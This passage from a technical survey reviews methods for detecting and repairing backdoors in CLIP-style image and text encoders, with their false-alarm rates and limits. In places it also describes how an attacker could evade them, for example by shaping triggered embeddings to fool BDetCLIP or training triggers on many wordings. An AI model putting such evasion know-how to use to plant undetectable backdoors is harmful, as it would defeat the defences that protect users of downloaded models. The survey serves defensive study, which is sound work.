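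Wang and colleagues trained 1,800 backdoored text encoders, with triggers between 1 and 15 tokens long, and fine-tuned 1,800 clean ones. They used CLIP and two related models, LongCLIP (which accepts longer texts) and SigLIP (which has a different training loss). The attacker tied the trigger to either a target text or a target image. The table's last column is calculated from the reported figures, assuming that each row has as many clean models as backdoored ones.

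| Model | Type of target | Backdoored models caught | Share of flagged models that had a backdoor | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 91.7% | 87.3% | 13% |
| CLIP | Image | 90.7% | 87.7% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | Text | 98.0% | 88.3% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | Image | 94.7% | 87.9% | 13% |
| SigLIP | Text | 79.7% | 100% | 0% |
| SigLIP | Image | 78.7% | 100% | 0% |

A false-alarm rate of 13% would be a problem for anyone who scans many downloaded models. If one CLIP model in 100 had a backdoor in its text encoder, only about 7% of the models that AMDET flagged would have one. In further experiments on CLIP, with what appear to be the same settings, only 75.7% of the flagged models had a backdoor, which would mean a false-alarm rate of about 31%.

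AMDET also depends heavily on the trusted model. Without the third term of the loss, it caught no backdoored models. Someone checking a fine-tuned copy of OpenAI's CLIP can use the original for comparison, but the need for a trusted model is a serious obstacle when a supplier has trained the model from scratch. An examiner also can't properly scan the trusted model, because comparing it with itself always gives a similarity of 1.

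Wang and colleagues tested AMDET against an attacker who knew the method and tried to suppress the similarity between tokens, and it still caught at least 96% of the models. They reported no other attempts at evasion. In a separate test with one to five triggers per model, AMDET caught about 80%, and the number of triggers made little difference. All the triggers were fixed words or phrases that worked in any prompt, so AMDET remains untested on triggers that work only in certain contexts.

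### A backdoor-like feature in OpenAI's CLIP

AMDET's search also succeeds on text encoders without a planted backdoor. It found the vector that made OpenAI's released text encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this vector a natural backdoor feature.

The practical danger is uncertain. Wang and colleagues inserted the vector directly among the token vectors, which someone who can only type text cannot do. They did not show that any sequence of real words has the same effect.

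Other models besides OpenAI's CLIP have backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data. One was a very small patch that acted as a trigger in an ordinary image classifier. The paper compares these weaknesses to unintended vulnerabilities in conventional software.

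To tell natural features from planted ones, AMDET calculates the loss at points on a two-dimensional grid around the vector it has found and measures the curvature at each point. The loss should form a smooth bowl around a planted trigger and an irregular surface around a natural feature. AMDET treats the feature as planted only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's training, which creates the bowl by optimising the model for the trigger. This explanation is incomplete, because AMDET finds the vector in a clean model by minimising the same loss, so its search should also end near a low point. The results suggest that the check helps but does not fully separate backdoored models from clean ones. Lowering the required share from 80% to 60% raised the detection rate from 97% to 100%, but the proportion of flagged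 models that were clean rose from 24% to 37%. Raising the required share to 90% lowered the detection rate to 90%, and 22% of flagged models were still clean.

These natural features make the word "clean" ambiguous. It can mean that nobody planted a backdoor in a model, or that no hidden pattern can take control of the model's output. OpenAI's text encoder may well meet the first definition, but it doesn't meet the second. A scan can't prove that a model meets either one. If DECREE finds no small patch, for example, an examiner can report that the image encoder shows no sign of a strong patch backdoor, but the text encoder and any parts added to CLIP still need their own checks.

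## Searching for a trigger against a chosen list of prompts

CLIP-Inspector (April 2026) and InverTune (2025) check a complete CLIP classifier against a list of candidate labels. CLIP-Inspector can find backdoors in the prompt network, which encoder scanners miss. It classified 47 of 50 prompt-tuned models correctly, but only ten of those models were clean. InverTune, which is mainly a repair method, identified the right target for all six attacks in its original tests but the wrong one in two later tests with image-wide triggers. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, which compares CLIP's labels with the output of a segmentation model, which locates objects in an image.

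| Method | Access | Label list | Images | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | Weights of the whole classifier | Must contain the target | 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the task | A verdict, a suspected target and a pattern | Short lists and classes that look alike |
| InverTune | Weights of both encoders | Must contain the target or a very similar label | 50,000 images from ImageNet | A suspected target, a recovered trigger and a repaired model, but no verdict | Some image-wide triggers |
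| Segmentation check | CLIP's ranked labels | Must contain the target | A set that includes triggered images | Suspicious images and labels | Ordinary mistakes by CLIP |

### Why encoder scanners miss the prompt network

The attack by Bai and colleagues puts the backdoor in CoCoOp's prompt network and leaves both encoders unchanged. A scanner such as DECREE therefore gives the backdoored classifier the same result as a clean one built on the same encoder.

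The similarity between an image *x* and a label *c* in such a classifier is

$$s_c(x) = u(x)^\top t_c(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is the image embedding and $t_c(x)$ is the embedding of the label's prompt after the network has adjusted it. Adding a trigger δ changes the similarity by

$$s_c(x+\delta) - s_c(x) = \big[u(x+\delta)-u(x)\big]^\top t_c(x+\delta) + u(x)^\top\big[t_c(x+\delta)-t_c(x)\big]$$

The first term comes from the change in the image embedding and the second from the change in the text embedding. For example, if a trigger raises a ship photograph's similarity to "truck" from 0.22 to 0.35, the change in the image embedding might contribute only 0.01 of that increase and the change in the text embedding the other 0.12.

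The image embedding has to move a little, because it is the prompt network's only input. Jindal and colleagues found that the network amplifies this small movement and shifts the text embeddings enough to change the classification.

These backdoors also work on classes of images that were not used to create them. Bai and colleagues tuned their models on 16 images per class and measured an average attack success rate of 99.5% on the classes used in tuning and 99.0% on other classes. An examiner can therefore search for the backdoor using photographs unrelated to the attacker's.

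### How CLIP-Inspector searches

For each label, CLIP-Inspector looks for one faint pattern that makes unrelated images match that label. It adds the same pattern δ to every image and minimises

$$L_c(\delta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[s_c(x_n+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c} s_k(x_n+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{with } |\delta_j| \leq \tfrac{4}{255} \text{ for every colour value } j$$

The expression in brackets is the margin between the label and its closest competitor. The limit means no colour value can change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

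The search starts from random noise and makes one pass through 1,000 images in batches of 32, which gives 32 steps. After each step, it resets any value that exceeds the limit to the limit. After the last step, it adds the pattern to images it has not used and counts how many the classifier assigns to the label.

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate at about 99% and compares the sizes of the triggers. CLIP-Inspector fixes the maximum strength of the pattern and compares the success rates. On Caltech101, this separated the attacker's target clearly from the other 49 classes:

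| Model | Success rate of the pattern for the target | Highest success rate for any other class | Average loss for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.5% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| BadCLIP | 94.7% | 28.5% | −8.2 |
| Blended | 99.0% | 26.3% | −11.2 |
| SIBA | 92.7% | 26.9% | −6.3 |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 22.7% | −4.6 |

The row for the clean model uses the class that the attacks targeted in the other four models. The losses are too large to be differences between raw cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 2 in magnitude. The researchers probably multiplied the similarities by CLIP's scale of about 100, in which case a loss of −8.2 is an average margin of 0.082.

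Jindal and colleagues compared the margin with two other losses on BadCLIP models from four datasets, and the margin worked best. The pattern for the target worked on 91% of images with the margin, 81% with cross-entropy (the loss in Neural Cleanse), and 78% with the label's similarity alone. A pattern that raises an image's similarity to "truck" and "lorry" equally improves the similarity to "truck" without changing any classification, but it doesn't increase the margin.

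The researchers recommend searching with at least 1,000 images. In BadCLIP models, the pattern found for the target worked on 95% of images after a search with 1,000 images, 89% with 500 and 60% with 100. But the search makes only one pass through the images, so with 100 it takes four steps. The success rate may have dropped because the search took fewer steps, in which case an examiner with few images could repeat the pass. Images from the classifier's own task gave a slightly higher rate, 98.6%.

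### From patterns to a verdict

CLIP-Inspector combines two signs of a backdoor, a high success rate and a low loss. It converts each into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which a class differs from the average of all the classes, and subtracts one from the other:

$$S(c) = z_{\text{success}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

It then standardises these scores in the same way and flags the model if the highest standardised score is at least 2. The class with that score is the suspected target.

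In the 50-model comparison, CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and passed nine of the ten clean ones, for an accuracy of 94%. Flagging every model would have given 80%. The AUROC of 0.973 is better evidence, since it does not depend on the mix of models or on the threshold. The detector named the right target class in 37 of the 38 backdoored models it flagged. In the other, a satellite-image classifier with the WaNet backdoor, it named a class that the backdoor did not target.

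The three errors were a false alarm on a clean aircraft classifier, a missed WaNet backdoor in a texture classifier and a missed BadCLIP backdoor in a satellite-image classifier. Jindal and colleagues attribute them to classes that are hard to tell apart. On classes left out of the tuning, the clean models for these datasets were only 32%, 50% and 48% accurate, the three lowest figures of the ten. They argue that attackers would not bother with a classifier this inaccurate. That argument is doubtful for the satellite-image classifier, because its clean model was 91% accurate on the classes it was tuned on.

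The search succeeded on the satellite-image model that the detector missed. It found a pattern for the attacker's target class that worked on 99.6% of images, so the detector must have failed when it compared the classes.

A short label list makes that comparison difficult. If *m* of *K* classes share the same high score and the rest share the same low one, the standardised value of the high scores is

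$$z = \sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}}$$

With one outlier, this gives a maximum of 7 for 50 labels and 3 for the satellite dataset's ten labels. If the search works equally well for two harmless classes, the maximum for ten labels falls to 1.5 and the detector reports the model as clean, which may be what happened here. With four labels or fewer, no class can reach 2, so CLIP-Inspector cannot flag a classifier that only separates safe images from unsafe ones. As with Neural Cleanse, an examiner could add unrelated labels for the test.

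### Is a threshold of 2 too low?

A threshold of 2 would normally cause many false alarms on a list of 50 labels. A value drawn from a normal distribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean with a probability of about 0.0228. If the scores of 50 classes were independent and normal, the chance that at least one exceeded 2 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{50} \approx 0.68$$

About 68% of clean models would then fail the test. After adjusting for the shorter lists of three datasets, the expected number of false alarms among the ten clean models was six, but only one occurred.

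The low false-alarm rate therefore depends on how clean models' scores happen to be distributed. Jindal and colleagues report that the highest score in clean models averaged 0.74, whereas the highest of 50 independent normal scores would average about 2.25. Ten clean models are too few to establish that others will behave the same way, because one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%.

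An extra rule may explain part of the gap. In a separate test, the researchers discarded a score because the pattern behind it worked on fewer than half of the images. In the clean Caltech101 model, no pattern worked on more than 34%, so this rule alone would mark the model as clean. The published algorithm does not include the rule, and it is unclear whether the main results used it. The rule is sensible either way, though it would also miss some weak backdoors.

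The examiner can also raise the threshold. At 3.5, the chance of a false alarm under the same assumptions falls to about 1%, and the threshold is still below the average highest score in backdoored models, which ranged from 5.3 to 6.1 depending on the attack. A threshold this high only works for long lists, because ten labels cannot produce a score above 3. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few models known to be clean or backdoored, if the examiner has them.

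### Encoder backdoors, evasion and repair

CLIP-Inspector uses the classifier's final similarities, so it should also detect a backdoor in the image encoder. Jindal and colleagues tested this on three CLIP models without a prompt network. The models' triggers were blended noise, a triangle and written text, and their scores of 6.2, 5.9 and 4.4 were all well above the threshold. The recovered pattern for the text trigger worked on only 62% of images, compared with 97% to 99% for the other two. The sample was small, with three models and one type of attack, and did not include the strong patch attacks on which DECREE performs well.

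The researchers also tried to evade their own detector. By their count, it still flagged eight of ten models, and the attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 64%. They excluded one of the ten because the recovered pattern worked on only 31% of images. But the pattern recovered from a model they counted as detected worked on just 32%, so applying the rule consistently leaves seven detections.

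The recovered pattern can also help repair the model. The examiner adds it to correctly labelled images and continues the prompt tuning, so that the network learns to ignore it. Across five attacks and ten datasets, this lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The success rate was still 64.6% after further tuning on clean images alone, 52.7% after tuning with random noise, and 47.0% after tuning with the pattern for a wrong class. SIBA was the only attack whose success rate fell below 10% with every method.

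These controls are good evidence that the recovered pattern activates the same backdoor as the attacker's trigger, though the two need not look alike. Structural similarity between clean images and images with the recovered pattern was about 0.94 for every attack, while for the attackers' own triggers it ranged from 0.51 for Blended to more than 0.999 for SIBA. The recovered pattern's visibility depends largely on the strength limit. Blended's trigger changes colour values by 40 or more, ten times the limit, yet CLIP-Inspector identified its target in all ten models.

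The main test was easier than a real examination because its candidate lists were short and always contained the target. A real examiner would have to test every label. Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour, so scanning ImageNet's 1,000 classes in groups of 50 would take up to 20 hours, but each class would be compared with only 49 others. Comparing all 1,000 at once could take more than two weeks, because each search would involve 20 times as many prompts.

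The attacks also all used fixed patterns or distortions. Jindal and colleagues exclude triggers based on an image's meaning, such as the presence of a particular object. They state that nobody had demonstrated such triggers on CLIP, but *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* had already described a CLIP backdoor that responds to a concept in the image.

### InverTune: identifying the target first

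Sun and colleagues published the first version of InverTune in June 2025. It is designed for zero-shot classifiers with a backdoored image encoder. InverTune first uses a single search to find the likely target, whereas CLIP-Inspector runs a separate search for every label.

That first search optimizes a single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, to move every image away from its correct text and towards whichever wrong text is closest. It doesn't aim at any particular wrong label. In a backdoored model, exploiting the backdoor is often the easiest way to move every image at once, so many of the misclassified images get the attacker's target label.

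InverTune counts how often the model predicts each label with and without the pattern, and picks the label with the largest increase:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big[P_{\text{pattern}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big]$$

Sun and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the label list and 50,000 images for the count. They tested six attacks on CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all with the target "mushroom". One of the six is also called BadCLIP but is a different attack from Bai and colleagues'. It uses an optimised patch and compromises the image encoder.

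| Attack | Trigger | Increase in "mushroom" (percentage points) | Next-largest increase | Attack success rate before repair | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch of noise | 39.9 | echidna, 23.3 | 87.7% | 0.02% |
| Blended | Noise blended over the image | 61.1 | doormat, 4.8 | 96.4% | 0.14% |
| SIG | Wave pattern over the image | 37.4 | agaric, 17.6 | 82.6% | 0.28% |
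| WaNet | Slight bending of the image | 26.4 | agaric, 26.0 | 96.2% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | White patch | 4.2 | pillow, 0.6 | 80.1% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP (patch version) | Optimised patch | 97.2 | agaric, 2.1 | 98.4% | 0.49% |

InverTune identified the target every time, but for WaNet its lead over "agaric", a kind of mushroom, was only 0.4 percentage points.

After identifying the target, InverTune reconstructs a trigger for it. Like Neural Cleanse, it optimises a mask *m* and a pattern, which together turn an image *x* into $x'$. The loss has four terms:

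$$L = 5\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\lVert u(x') - u(x)\rVert_2 + \big(1 - \text{SSIM}(x', x)\big) + 0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy over the label list, which moves the image towards the target text. The second keeps the image embedding close to its original position. The third uses structural similarity (SSIM) to keep the picture looking the same, and the fourth keeps the mask small. Neural Cleanse has only the first and fourth of these terms.

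The embedding term helps the search find some triggers, even though a trigger has to move the embedding. Without the term, the recovered trigger's success rate fell from 90% to 25% for Blended and from 76% to 10% for SIG, but changed little for BadNet's simple patch. With all four terms, the recovered triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images, slightly less often than the attackers' own triggers.

To repair the model, InverTune compares the network's activations for images with and without the recovered trigger and selects the neurons that differ most. It then adjusts only those neurons so that the trigger no longer changes their activations, while a second term in the loss preserves the model's similarities for clean images. This takes 200 steps with a batch of 64 images. Across the six attacks, the average success rate fell from 90.2% to 0.3%, and average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.6%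 to 55.0%.

The reconstruction step is necessary. When Sun and colleagues used the original perturbation for the repair, the patch version of BadCLIP still had a success rate of 54%. A model with four targets needed a second round of repair to bring every success rate below 3%.

InverTune does not detect whether a model has a backdoor, because some label always has the largest increase. On a clean CLIP model, that label was "wool" in one run and "desktop computer" in another. The triggers recovered for these labels worked on less than 0.2% of images, compared with at least 76% in the backdoored models. Repeating the search and measuring how often the recovered trigger works might therefore be a usable test, as Sun and colleagues also suggest, but two runs on one clean model are not enough to set a threshold.

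### When InverTune names the wrong target

The repair depends on the first step finding the target label or one close to it. When Sun and colleagues used "agaric" in place of "mushroom", the attack success rate still fell to 1%. With "maillot", the label with the third-largest increase, it stayed at 49%, and with the unrelated label "bee" at 79%. They argue that ImageNet's 1,000 labels will nearly always include something close to the real target. The agaric result supports this for one pair of closely related labels, but they did not report a test in which the target was missing from the list.

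Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, found a more serious problem, which is that InverTune can pick the wrong target. They took a model backdoored with the patch version of BadCLIP, whose target was "banana", and replaced the patch with an optimised pattern over the whole image. InverTune then named "screen" as the target, and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time after its repair. When the researchers supplied the right target and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.5%.

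The same happened with the image-encoder attack by Liu and Zhang, which also uses an image-wide pattern. InverTune identified "maraca" as the target, while the true target, "mushroom", ranked ninth. After the repair, the attack still succeeded 55.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues explain that InverTune's first search uses a patch, so it tends to miss a backdoor that responds to a pattern over the whole image. They compared patch and image-wide searches on two backdoored models, without specifying the target class. For Liu and Zhang's attack, an image-wide pattern raised the target's probability by 31 percentage points and a patch raised it by 0.03. For the patch version of BadCLIP, a patch raised it by 3.4 points and an image-wide pattern by 0.1. The search that matched the trigger type ranked the target first among 1,000 classes on both models, while the other search ranked it 218th on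 the first model and 147th on the second.

This explanation is incomplete, because InverTune identified the targets of Blended and SIG, whose triggers also cover the whole image. It may have more trouble with triggers that the attacker has optimised. Sun and colleagues offer a proof that the first search will find the target if the backdoor is the model's easiest weakness to exploit, but with these triggers there were evidently easier weaknesses for a patch to exploit. An examiner can reduce the risk of missing the target by running both kinds of search and treating every label flagged by either one as a possible target.

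GARD itself avoids the problem by repairing the model without identifying a target. It searches for the patch and the image-wide pattern that change an image's embedding most, then trains the encoder to give the altered images their original embeddings. In tests with six attacks and two types of encoder, it lowered every attack success rate below 1%. It needs about 20,000 clean images, and including two poisoned images among them left a success rate of 69%. GARD also doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor, but an owner who is willing to repair the model without knowing may not need it to.

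### Checking CLIP against a segmentation model

The segmentation check looks for labels that CLIP assigns to an image even though nothing in the image matches them. One backdoored CLIP model had "umbrella" as its target, so it ranked "umbrella" first for a triggered photograph of a boat on a river. The method gives CLIP's top labels to a segmentation model, which tries to locate each object. Here the segmentation model finds the boat and the water but no umbrella. CLIP then classifies each located region separately, and if none of the regions is labeled "umbrella" either, the method reports "umbrella" as a possible target.

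Hossain and colleagues added triggers to 500 or 1,000 images from each of two datasets, and the method detected 87% to 90% of these images. They then repaired a backdoored version of OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 250,000 clean image–text pairs, chosen to include more of the affected labels. This reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 13.9%. CleanCLIP, an earlier repair method, reduced it to 17.0% on the same model.

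The check needs no gradients, so it could run on a hosted service that returns several ranked labels. But it can find a backdoor only if it examines images that contain the trigger, and someone checking a newly delivered model usually has none. Hossain and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate for clean images. False alarms could be common, because CLIP can name an absent object by mistake and one of their backdoored models classified only 19% of ImageNet images correctly.

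## Checking images during use, including models that answer in sentences

Most input-level detectors, which check incoming images, don't need the model's weights, but few can work from only the label or sentence the model outputs. On CLIP classifiers, the best ones reach an AUROC above 0.9 against common attacks but do worse against a trigger optimised for CLIP. Those with published false-alarm rates on CLIP flag a quarter or more of clean images. On models that answer in sentences, detectors stopped nearly every attack in their own tests, but most of those attacks make the model write a fixed text.

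None of these methods can determine whether the model itself has a backdoor, and a few flagged images may be false alarms. Checking the model requires a model-level scanner, such as DECREE for image encoders or *EntropyScan* for models that answer in sentences.

The table lists the main detectors. A dash means that the main results include no false-alarm rate.

| Detector | What it changes | Output it needs | False alarms on clean images |
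|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The image | Class probabilities | – |
| SCALE-UP, TeCo | The image | Predicted labels | – |
| BDetCLIP | The class descriptions | Image and text embeddings | – |
| Subspace Detection | The wording of the predicted label | Image and text embeddings | – |
| CLIPGuard | Regions of the image | Image embeddings and similarities to texts | – (clean accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points) |
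| BackdoorIDS | How much of the image is visible | Image embeddings | 24% to 28% |
| Trap on Text | The user's prompt | Text and token probabilities | – (clean accuracy did not change) |
| CleanSight | Nothing | Attention weights | About 1% by design |
| STRIP-P | The image | Text | – |
| ONION-R | The wording of the answer | Text | – |

### Tests borrowed from ordinary classifiers

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo all alter an image and record how the prediction changes. STRIP blends the image separately with several others. A photograph of a ship blended with pictures of dogs and houses should give uncertain predictions, but if it contains a trigger for "truck", the model may confidently answer "truck" every time. STRIP measures uncertainty as entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability, and flags images with low entropy.

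SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values by increasing factors and counts how often the label stays the same. Triggered images tend to keep their label. TeCo damages the image in different ways, such as noise and blur, and records how much of each it takes to change the label. These amounts should be similar for a clean image and vary more for a triggered one, because a trigger may withstand blur but not noise.

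*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) compared all three with its own detector on backdoored CLIP models. The table shows AUROCs on ImageNet, averaged over three targets except for BadCLIP (patch version), which had one. In the columns marked "correct captions", the attacker added the trigger only to images that showed the target.

| Detector | Patch | Blended | Patch, correct captions | Blended, correct captions | BadCLIP | Time for 50,000 images |
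|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 254 minutes |
| SCALE-UP | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 9 minutes |
| TeCo | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 638 minutes |
| BDetCLIP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 3 minutes |

STRIP does worse than guessing on blended triggers, ranking clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. On a CLIP model that Niu and colleagues trained from scratch on poisoned data, its AUROC for the blended trigger was 0.005, so reversing the rule would have given 0.995. Mixing in another picture probably dilutes a trigger that covers the whole image, making the prediction less stable instead of more. But an operator doesn't know the type of trigger in advance, and the reversed rule would fail against BadCLIP. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high entropy might work, though with more false alarms.

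TeCo is the strongest of the three against ordinary triggers, but it takes about three quarters of a second per image. It is also less reliable on other datasets, with an AUROC of only 0.64 for a patch trigger on Caltech101.

### BDetCLIP: changing the descriptions

CLIP also allows a test that keeps the image fixed and changes the class texts. A photograph of a goldfish should match an accurate description of a goldfish much better than a text that switches to another subject. A trigger is usually a meaningless pattern, so the embedding of a triggered image should reflect few of the details in any description, and changing the text should affect the match less. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (Niu et al., ICML 2025) introduced BDetCLIP, which is based on this idea.

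The detector works as follows:

1. A language model writes several accurate sentences about each class, covering features such as shape, colour and behaviour.
2. It also writes one short, unrelated sentence per class, which the detector adds to the class name. For example, "A photo of a goldfish" might continue with a sentence about sunlight on a city street.
3. The text encoder turns all these texts into embeddings, and the detector averages the accurate ones for each class.
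4. For each incoming image, the detector subtracts the similarity to the spoiled text from the similarity to the accurate ones, and adds up the differences over all the classes.
5. It flags the image if the total is below a threshold.

With $\bar t_j$ for the averaged accurate embedding of class *j*, $r_j$ for the spoiled one and *K* for the number of classes, the score is

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\cos(u(x), \bar t_j) - \cos(u(x), r_j)\big]$$

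Here is an example with invented numbers. The same photograph of a ship appears without and with a trigger for "truck".

| Class | Clean photo, accurate text | Clean photo, spoiled text | Triggered photo, accurate text | Triggered photo, spoiled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Truck | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Bird | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The differences for the clean photograph are 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02, a total of 0.12. For the triggered one they are 0.01, 0.02 and 0, a total of 0.03. A threshold of 0.08 would flag only the triggered photograph.

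The results were similar for other types of model and data. The average AUROC was 0.94 with a vision transformer as the image encoder, 0.93 for CLIP models trained from scratch on poisoned data, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on food and object datasets. The wording of the spoiled texts matters more than the number of accurate ones. Raising the length limit for the unrelated sentences from 10 words to 30 lowered the AUROC for the blended trigger from 0.89 to 0.64. Using one accurate sentence per class instead of five lowered the average only from 0.964 to 0.950.

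At an AUROC of 0.96, a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images would also flag about 20% of clean ones, if both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread.

The formula also reveals a weakness. If all the embeddings have length 1, the sum simplifies to

$$\Omega(x) = u(x)^\top D, \qquad D = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(\bar t_j - r_j)$$

The detector is fast because it uses the same vector *D* for every image and only measures how far the image embedding points in that direction. But triggered images tend to have similar embeddings, so they will also have similar scores, and the detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who controls training could choose an embedding for triggered images that scores as high as a clean image's. Niu and colleagues leave attacks on their detector to future work.

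BadCLIP's trigger may already come close to this, since BDetCLIP's AUROC against it was only 0.69. Applying the repair method CleanCLIP to the same model left the attack succeeding 90% of the time but raised BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.91. A repair can therefore make triggered images easier to detect even when it fails to remove the backdoor.

### Rewording the predicted label

*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes only the wording of the label the model predicts, while keeping its meaning. A clean photograph of a ship is close to "a photo of a ship" and to paraphrases of it, whereas a triggered image is close to the attacker's target text but farther from its paraphrases.

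For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of *s* corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2s}$. In another invented example, a clean image has a similarity of 0.30 to its label and 0.28 to a paraphrase, which gives distances of 1.18 and 1.20. A triggered image with similarities of 0.35 and 0.22 has distances of 1.14 and 1.25, so it is closer than the clean image to the label text and farther from the paraphrase.

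A single paraphrase is an unreliable test, so Song and colleagues use many variants in a method called Subspace Detection. A summary of their paper on the website Paper Notes gives the steps:

1. Collect variants of the predicted label by paraphrasing it, translating it and changing its font.
2. Find the few directions in which the embeddings of these texts vary most, using principal component analysis. These directions define a small region of the embedding space around the label's meaning.
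3. Sample points in this region that lie beyond the variants, on the side away from the original text.
4. Measure the image embedding's average distance from the sampled points, and flag the image if the distance is above a threshold. A small set of clean images sets the threshold.

The third step is essential. Sampling towards the original text instead of away from it lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.53 for a patch trigger and from 0.93 to 0.25 for WaNet's slight warping.

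Paper Notes reports an average AUROC of 0.92 over seven attacks on ImageNet, compared with 0.46 for STRIP and 0.58 for SCALE-UP. Paraphrasing alone reached 0.69. On two collections of drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes, Subspace Detection scored 0.86 and 0.87. These figures are not directly comparable with BDetCLIP's, which come from different attacks. An attacker could try to defeat the test by training the trigger on many wordings of the target.

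Song and colleagues report that a triggered image's similarity to text changes a lot when the text is changed, while Niu and colleagues built BDetCLIP on the finding that it changes little. The two findings can both be true because BDetCLIP adds up the changes over every class, and the target is only one of 1,000 on ImageNet. A triggered image's similarity scores can depend heavily on the exact wording used for the target class but very little on how the other classes are described.

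Both methods need embeddings of images and of texts that the operator chooses. A hosted service that returns only the best-matching label doesn't provide them.

### Covering parts of the image

CLIPGuard, the region-level defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, tries to find the trigger and paint over it. It divides the image into a grid, usually 8 by 8, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the image embedding moves. A segmentation model then outlines the objects and shapes in the most sensitive cells. CLIPGuard fills in each outlined region *r* with plausible background and calculates

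$$\text{score}(r) = \alpha\,\lVert u(\hat x_r) - u(x)\rVert_2 + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\cos(u(x),t_i) - \cos(u(\hat x_r),t_i)\big]$$

where $\hat x_r$ is the image with the region filled in, and $t_1$ to $t_k$ are the embeddings of the texts that best match the original image. The weights α and β balance the two parts. A region has a high score if removing it moves the embedding a long way and weakens the match with the predicted labels. CLIPGuard keeps the repainted version of such regions and classifies the result.

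Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call the defence fully black-box because it needs no weights, gradients or clean images. But it needs image embeddings and image-text similarities, which many hosted classifiers don't return.

They tested it on a CLIP image encoder with four traditional attacks. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 98.1% to 4.2% and accuracy from 58.3% to 54.7%. Each image took 0.16 seconds on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

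The lost accuracy shows that CLIPGuard also damages clean images, as its formula suggests. Painting over the ship in a photograph moves the embedding and weakens the match with "ship", just as painting over a trigger weakens the match with "truck". The score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the results depend heavily on the thresholds, one of which the researchers set separately for each dataset.

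There are other reasons for caution. The ten ImageNet classes are easy to tell apart, so an accuracy of 58% before any defence suggests a problem with the model or the test. The paper reports one experiment twice, with a clean accuracy of 52.4% in one place and 58.4% in the other. It also doesn't explain why the defence worked against blended triggers, which cover the whole image and have no single region to remove.

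Another attack in the paper uses words printed in the picture, which can mislead CLIP without any backdoor. CLIPGuard lowered this attack's success rate from about 95% to between 3% and 5%. That is useful, but it means a suspicious region may come from an ordinary weakness of CLIP. An examiner can paste the region onto other clean images and check whether they all get the same label. If they do, and a trusted CLIP model labels the same altered images correctly, the suspect model probably has a backdoor.

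*BackdoorIDS* needs only the image embedding and doesn't locate the trigger. It divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one by one in random order, stopping when three quarters are hidden. The embedding of a clean image should change gradually, while that of a triggered image should hardly change at first, because the trigger dominates it, and then should jump when the trigger stops working.

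To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS multiplies the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings by 50 for CLIP and uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering method that links nearby points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. If the embeddings form more than one cluster, the detector flags the image. For example, an average distance of 0.002 gives a radius of 0.1, wide enough to link the small steps of a clean image. A triggered image might start with an average distance of 0.0002, which gives a radius of 0.01, and a later jump of 0.3 would split the embeddings into two clusters.

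Against the patch version of BadCLIP, BackdoorIDS caught 93% of triggered images with one image encoder and 96% with another, but it also flagged 28% and 26% of clean images, respectively. In a stream of 1,000 images, including 50 with a trigger, the better result would mean 48 correct alarms and about 245 false ones. Two competing detectors had similar false-alarm rates but caught fewer triggered images.

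*BackdoorIDS* reports that a larger radius would sharply reduce false alarms and miss only a few more triggers, but an operator would need some clean images to choose the radius. Compression is a more serious problem, because the detector stopped working on one of the CLIP models when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

### Models that answer in sentences

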